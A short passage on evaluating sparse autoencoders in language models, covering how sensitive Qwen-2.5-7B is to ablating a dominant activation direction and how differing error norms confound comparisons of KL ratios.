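Removing a direction that still dominates matters because the model can be very sensitive to it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the activation's component along this direction with its average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same along a random direction raised it only to 2.59. Covariance-matched noise in such a model could greatly increase the loss for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

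When SAEs have different error norms, comparing their KL ratios mixes the effect of error direction with the effect of error size. A ratio that rises or falls steadily with L0 or dictionary size suggests this problem. If SAEs of each design are available at several values of L0, one can compare those with similar error norms. Otherwise, one can scale each SAE's errors over the same range of norms and compare the full KL curves.
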